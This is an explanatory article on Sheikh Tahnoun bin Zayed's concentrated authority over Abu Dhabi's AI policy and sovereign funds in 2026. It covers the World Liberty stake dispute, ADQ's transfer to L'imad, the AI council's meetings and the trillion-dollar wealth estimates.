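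World Liberty and the White House both deny a connection between the stake and the administration's actions on chips. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any claim of a link was "100% false", but did not dispute the sale itself. David Warrington, speaking for the White House, said that the president "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither was speaking for Tahnoun, G42 or the Emirati government.

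Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the deal "corruption, plain and simple". She urged several officials, including Steve Witkoff, to testify about whether they had profited from it. Democrats were then in the minority, so she could not compel them to appear.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the stake's timing and the later chip approvals. Earlier that month, Trump had confirmed he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors. If that is true, the stake cannot have influenced his decision on chips, but it could have influenced officials who knew about it.

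## The transfer of ADQ and the debate over concentrated authority (2026)

On 30 January 2026, Tahnoun lost one of his two large state investors when the Abu Dhabi government announced that ADQ's assets would go to L'imad Holding, a sovereign fund under Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed. Khaled is also Tahnoun's vice-chairman on the AIATC. The announcement came a few days before the World Liberty stake became public, but there is no known connection between the transfer and the World Liberty affair.

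### ADQ moves to L'imad

The government launched L'imad in 2025. L'imad made its first public deal that October, buying 42.54 per cent of the property company Modon from IHC, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad*. IHC, which Tahnoun chairs, said it sold the stake because it did not want too much of its portfolio in one sector. Khaled became L'imad's chairman in January 2026, the month of the ADQ transfer.

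The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs made the decision, as Darasha reported for the business news service Zawya. The Ruler chairs the council, and Khaled and Tahnoun were both members in 2024. Unless the membership changed before the decision, Tahnoun was on the council that took ADQ away from him. His view of the decision is unknown. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention him.

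ADQ brought L'imad more than $263 billion in assets. The combined portfolio has over 250 subsidiaries, including Etihad Airways, the health care group PureHealth and Abu Dhabi Ports. The utility Taqa and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company are probably the most relevant to AI, because data centres need a lot of electricity. ADQ had also signed a $25 billion partnership to build power plants in the United States, partly to supply data centres there.

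The transfer's official purpose was to create a "sovereign investment powerhouse" and support the continuity of investment policy. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) focused on Khaled and described his weight in the emirate as having "ballooned" within days. The transfer may have had more to do with strengthening the Ruler's heir than with reducing Tahnoun's authority, although it did both. Tahnoun kept ADIA, which is nearly four times the size of ADQ.

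Two other council members changed jobs. Jassem Al Zaabi, who had been vice-chairman of ADQ's board, became L'imad's managing director and chief executive. Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi, ADQ's founding chief executive, left the day before the merger to run Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that manages about $115 billion and holds stakes in OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lunate's anchor investors were ADQ and Chimera Investment, both of which Semafor connects to Tahnoun.

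It is unclear whether Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the AIATC's secretary general, sits on L'imad's board, because coverage of the merger names only the chairman and the chief executive.

ADQ's chairman and chief executive both sat on the AIATC, and L'imad's chairman and chief executive now do too. The council can still deal directly with the people who run these companies, but its own chairman no longer leads them.

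### Tahnoun's offices in late 2026

Profiles written before February 2026 still list Tahnoun as chairman of ADQ, and some later ones have copied this. The table gives the latest date for which there is good evidence of each office.

| Office | Held from | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | February 2016 | 26 October 2026 |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | March 2023 | 26 October 2026 |
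| Chair, MGX | March 2024 | 19 October 2026 |
| Chair, AIATC | January 2024 | 6 October 2026 |
| Chair, ADIA | March 2023 | April 2026 |
| Chair, IHC | By 2021 | April 2026 |
| Chair, G42 | By January 2024 | About May 2025 |
| Chair, ADQ | April 2019 | Ended January 2026 |

The April dates come from *Abu Dhabi's $275 billion secret*, an article on IHC by Davidson (2026), a scholar of Gulf politics. The evidence that Tahnoun chairs G42 is older. It comes from The Cipher Brief's *Security Will Be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, published around the time the Abu Dhabi AI campus was announced. He probably still holds the post.

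Tahnoun's current posts at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Royal Group are less certain. The Guardian published an investigation of him around 1 October 2026. Shqipmedia's *Princi, spiunazhi dhe AI-ja* (2026), an Albanian summary of that investigation, connects him with the bank and credits him with founding Royal Group, but does not give his current post at either. It also mentions Alterra, a large climate investment fund, without calling him its chairman. There is no clear sign that he received a new chairmanship in exchange for ADQ.

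### The council meeting of 6 October 2026

Eight months after the transfer, the AIATC's membership was largely unchanged. Tahnoun chaired its meeting on 6 October, and all ten other members from the October 2025 list attended, according to the state news agency's report in Al Bayan. They included Al Suwaidi, who had joined the council as head of ADQ but no longer worked there. He was also the federal minister of investment, which might be reason enough to keep him. But the Ruler appoints members by name, so they do not automatically lose their seats when they change jobs.

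Saif Saeed Ghobash also attended, although he is not a member of the AIATC. He is secretary general of the Executive Council and head of the crown prince's office. His presence let Khaled's staff see the AIATC's business directly, and it may help the Executive Council follow up on matters that need its approval.

The agenda covered the UAE-US AI campus, research, specialist training and recruitment, and support for open-source AI models. Members also reviewed the plan for the emirate's government to run fully on AI by 2027. Tahnoun said Abu Dhabi wanted to help develop AI as well as adopt it, and that investment, research and foreign partnerships should build a scientific base in the emirate. As with the 2025 meetings, the public account includes no vote, budget or new policy.

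The October 2026 report ends by calling the council Abu Dhabi's "highest authority" (in Arabic, *al-sulta al-ulya*) for projects, investments and research in AI and advanced technology. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, the notice of the October 2025 reconstitution, credited the council with "regulation, implementation, and development" of policies. The introduction to the media office's index of council news is milder still, describing the council only as guiding policies and strategies. The 2026 report is the earliest known use of the stronger phrase, though an earlier notice may have contained it.

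The phrase comes from the closing paragraph of a news report, which cannot enlarge the council's legal powers. It is also hard to reconcile with the position of the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the national oil company. If one of these entities wanted to put several billion dollars into data centres, the AIATC could claim authority because the project concerned AI, and the Supreme Council could claim it because the project concerned state money. The Supreme Council would presumably prevail, because the Ruler chairs it. The AIATC may be the highest body that deals specifically with AI, but the decision on ADQ shows that a higher body can rearrange the funds that AIATC members run.

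### What the trillion-dollar estimates count

Journalists often express Tahnoun's power as a single sum. Coverage of the World Liberty stake in February 2026 valued his empire at more than $1.3 trillion and described it as a mix of personal wealth and government funds. TIME's profile *Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan*, published soon after Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, gave a figure of $1.5 trillion, "including two sovereign wealth funds". Shqipmedia and the Arabic news site Arabi21 report that the Guardian's investigation also used a figure of about $1.5 trillion.

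None of these accounts gives a full breakdown, but there are figures for the likely parts.

| Institution | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ADIA | About $1 trillion | Estimated assets, January 2026 |
| ADQ | $263 billion | Total assets, January 2026 |
| IHC | $72 billion | Total assets, 2023 |
| IHC | About $275 billion | Market value of its shares, April 2026 |
| Royal Group | About $300 billion | Assets, as reported in October 2026 |
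| First Abu Dhabi Bank | About $318 billion | Total assets, end of 2023 |

The assets of ADIA, ADQ and IHC total about $1.34 trillion, or about $1.54 trillion if IHC is counted at its market value instead. The two usual estimates might differ only in how they value IHC, but this is a guess, and other combinations give similar totals.

Adding all the rows together would count IHC twice. It may also count some of Royal Group's wealth twice, because Tahnoun moved many of the group's businesses into IHC. The total would also include the bank's assets without subtracting what it owes its depositors.

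Removing ADQ lowers an estimate of $1.3 trillion to about $1.04 trillion, and one of $1.5 trillion to about $1.24 trillion, a reduction of about a fifth. In April 2026, Davidson still attributed more than $1.5 trillion in "sovereign capital" to Tahnoun and counted ADQ towards it, though he noted in the same sentence that ADQ had become part of L'imad. ADIA and ADQ together come to only about $1.26 trillion, so even with ADQ counted, his figure must have included something else or assumed a larger ADIA. The Guardian's figure is harder to correct because it is unclear whether it included ADQ.

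Without ADQ, ADIA accounts for at least four fifths of the total. Tahnoun has the least formal power over particular investments at ADIA, because the managing director and his staff choose them. In January, a resolution was enough to move $263 billion from one chairman to another, which shows that chairing a fund is very different from owning it. His position at IHC is probably stronger. Davidson describes him as the man who controls the company, and no government body is known to have replaced a chairman there.

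Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, reported in September 2026 that it had more than $100 billion in AI capital. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, found that the announcement described the money both as held there and as already deployed, and that a single fund made up half of it. That fund is almost certainly MGX's $49 billion fund. If so, Tahnoun chairs the company that manages about half of the AI capital ADGM counted, a much higher share than he oversees of the emirate's total wealth.

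### Criticism

The Guardian's investigation raised the problem of separating Tahnoun's personal wealth from that of the ruling family and the state. On paper, the government owns ADIA, but the private companies are harder to classify, and people and assets move between them and state-owned ones. Within three months, L'imad bought a large stake in Modon from IHC, and the head of ADQ left for a firm that ADQ had helped to finance. Neither move was necessarily improper, but to judge whether L'imad paid IHC a fair price, an outsider would have to find out who acted for each side and whether any of them answered to both.

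Mira Al Hussein, an Emirati sociologist, made a more specific criticism. According to Shqipmedia, she told The Guardian that local entrepreneurs complain in private that businesses tied to Tahnoun, together with the sovereign funds, can push private firms out of some sectors, such as health care. These complaints are second-hand and do not establish how many firms have suffered, but they are plausible, since a private clinic would struggle to compete with a group backed by a sovereign fund. The problem also extends beyond Tahnoun, because PureHealth has moved from ADQ to the crown prince's fund, and the change of chairman will not have made it a weaker competitor.

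Critics see the same blurring in the World Liberty purchase. A document by minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee calls the purchase an investment by Emirati officials and identifies Tahnoun by his security post, whereas the press reports traced it to a company linked to him. World Liberty and the White House deny that the stake influenced policy.

Critics also object that there is no independent check on Tahnoun's decisions, and little in the public record contradicts them. The council publishes no minutes, and the head of the federal audit body is a member. Tahnoun has given no major interviews, and Shqipmedia reports that many people who work with him are under confidentiality agreements. Such agreements are common in business but harder to justify when the same person directs public policy.

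Davidson offers the most interesting version of the conflict-of-interest argument because he presents the conflict mainly as an advantage. He writes that IHC benefits from an "intelligence premium" because risk assessments, diplomatic intelligence and market information all reach one decision-maker, who oversees security, sovereign wealth and the largest listed company. That would be a serious grievance for a competitor or an investor on the other side of a trade. Davidson's article shows that Tahnoun is in a position to use state intelligence to make investments for IHC, which is a reason for having rules against it, but it gives no example or other evidence that he has done so.

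### The case for one person in several posts

Davidson calls the Emirati model "sovereign capitalism". It blends the state-led development of East Asian economies with concentrated personal authority, which he calls "advanced sultanism". In his view, the model can mobilise money faster and on a larger scale than democracies can. He was promoting a book on IHC at the time, but he acknowledged the governance questions and wrote that critics and admirers "both have a point".

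His evidence is mixed. IHC's assets grew from $200 million to $72 billion between 2019 and 2023, but some of that growth came from Royal Group companies that it often acquired for one dirham each. Such transfers make a listed company larger without showing that anyone invested well. G42's switch from Chinese to American suppliers is better evidence, because it would have been harder for a company whose chairman had no government role.

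The argument that concentrated authority improves coordination best fits Tahnoun's particular set of offices. Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, described him as central to both technology and security in the UAE, and his visit that March as the sign of a "transformative shift" in relations with the United States. American officials could discuss chips, investment and security with one visitor. But agreements reached quickly can still take a long time to carry out. The AI campus, for example, was not yet operating in late October 2026.

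Supporters also cite continuity. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) credited the country's progress to "long-term thinking and alignment from top leaders". Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador to Washington, told Axios that those leaders had begun preparing early. The government created a ministerial post for AI in 2017 and opened MBZUAI in 2019. Both steps came years before the AIATC existed, so they are evidence of a consistent national policy but only weak evidence for giving so many posts to one person. The ADQ transfer supports the same conclusion, because the government presented it as a measure for continuity even though it took a post away from Tahnoun, and the council kept the same members.

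Praise in the Emirati press is warmer but less informative. In an Al Bayan column of 26 October 2026, Faisal Al Shamsi wrote that Tahnoun's work strengthened the country's independence and competitiveness. He cited a grant in Tahnoun's name for about 350 university students over six years and MGX's investment in the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. The column contains no criticism, but it describes these efforts as an extension of the president's approach, which implies that Tahnoun is carrying out the president's policy.

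### Other holders of power

Tahnoun has described his authority as delegated. When the Ruler reissued the council's membership in October 2025, The National reported that Tahnoun welcomed the decision and said, "We draw inspiration from this confidence". The Ruler could replace Tahnoun with another resolution, but the Ruler has never removed a member, so nobody knows how readily he would. Even if removed from the AIATC, Tahnoun would still have G42, IHC and MGX, through which he might keep much of his influence over AI.

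The clearest example of power moving away from Tahnoun is Khaled, who now chairs L'imad as well as the Executive Council. Before the merger, Tahnoun chaired two of Abu Dhabi's three largest state investors. Now he chairs one, ADIA, while Khaled chairs L'imad and Sheikh Mansour chairs Mubadala. ADIA is by far the largest, so control is divided unequally among the three men.

Khaled also has ties to ATRC, the older research council, where he launched a new venture, according to Aletihad. Intelligence Online's *Des remous au sein de la R&D de défense du prince héritier* (2026) describes the Technology Innovation Institute, ATRC's research arm, as part of the crown prince's defence research and reports a power struggle at the top. Its summary does not link Tahnoun to the dispute. If that description is right, some of the emirate's most sensitive research has closer ties to Khaled than to Tahnoun,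 who chairs the AIATC, although Faisal Al Bannai of ATRC sits on that council.

At the federal level, Sheikh Mansour, a vice president of the UAE, chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. In May 2026 it reviewed whether ministries were ready to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, according to Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026). On 13 October, a week after the AIATC met, the ministerial council discussed both FedAI, a shared system that connects ministries to AI agents, and plans to train federal staff, as Al Bayan reported. AI is only part of the ministerial council's work, and the same meeting also dealt with taxes, public health and emergency stocks of goods.

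Mansour's council therefore limits Tahnoun's reach in one respect, because it oversees how federal ministries use AI and the AIATC does not. Its reported agenda did not include chips, data centres or investments in AI companies, so it does not appear to compete with him in those areas, where he remains the most powerful official below the Ruler. Khaled and Mansour can restrain him, but all three belong to the ruling family, and a private firm with a complaint about G42 or MGX could not count on either man to take its side.
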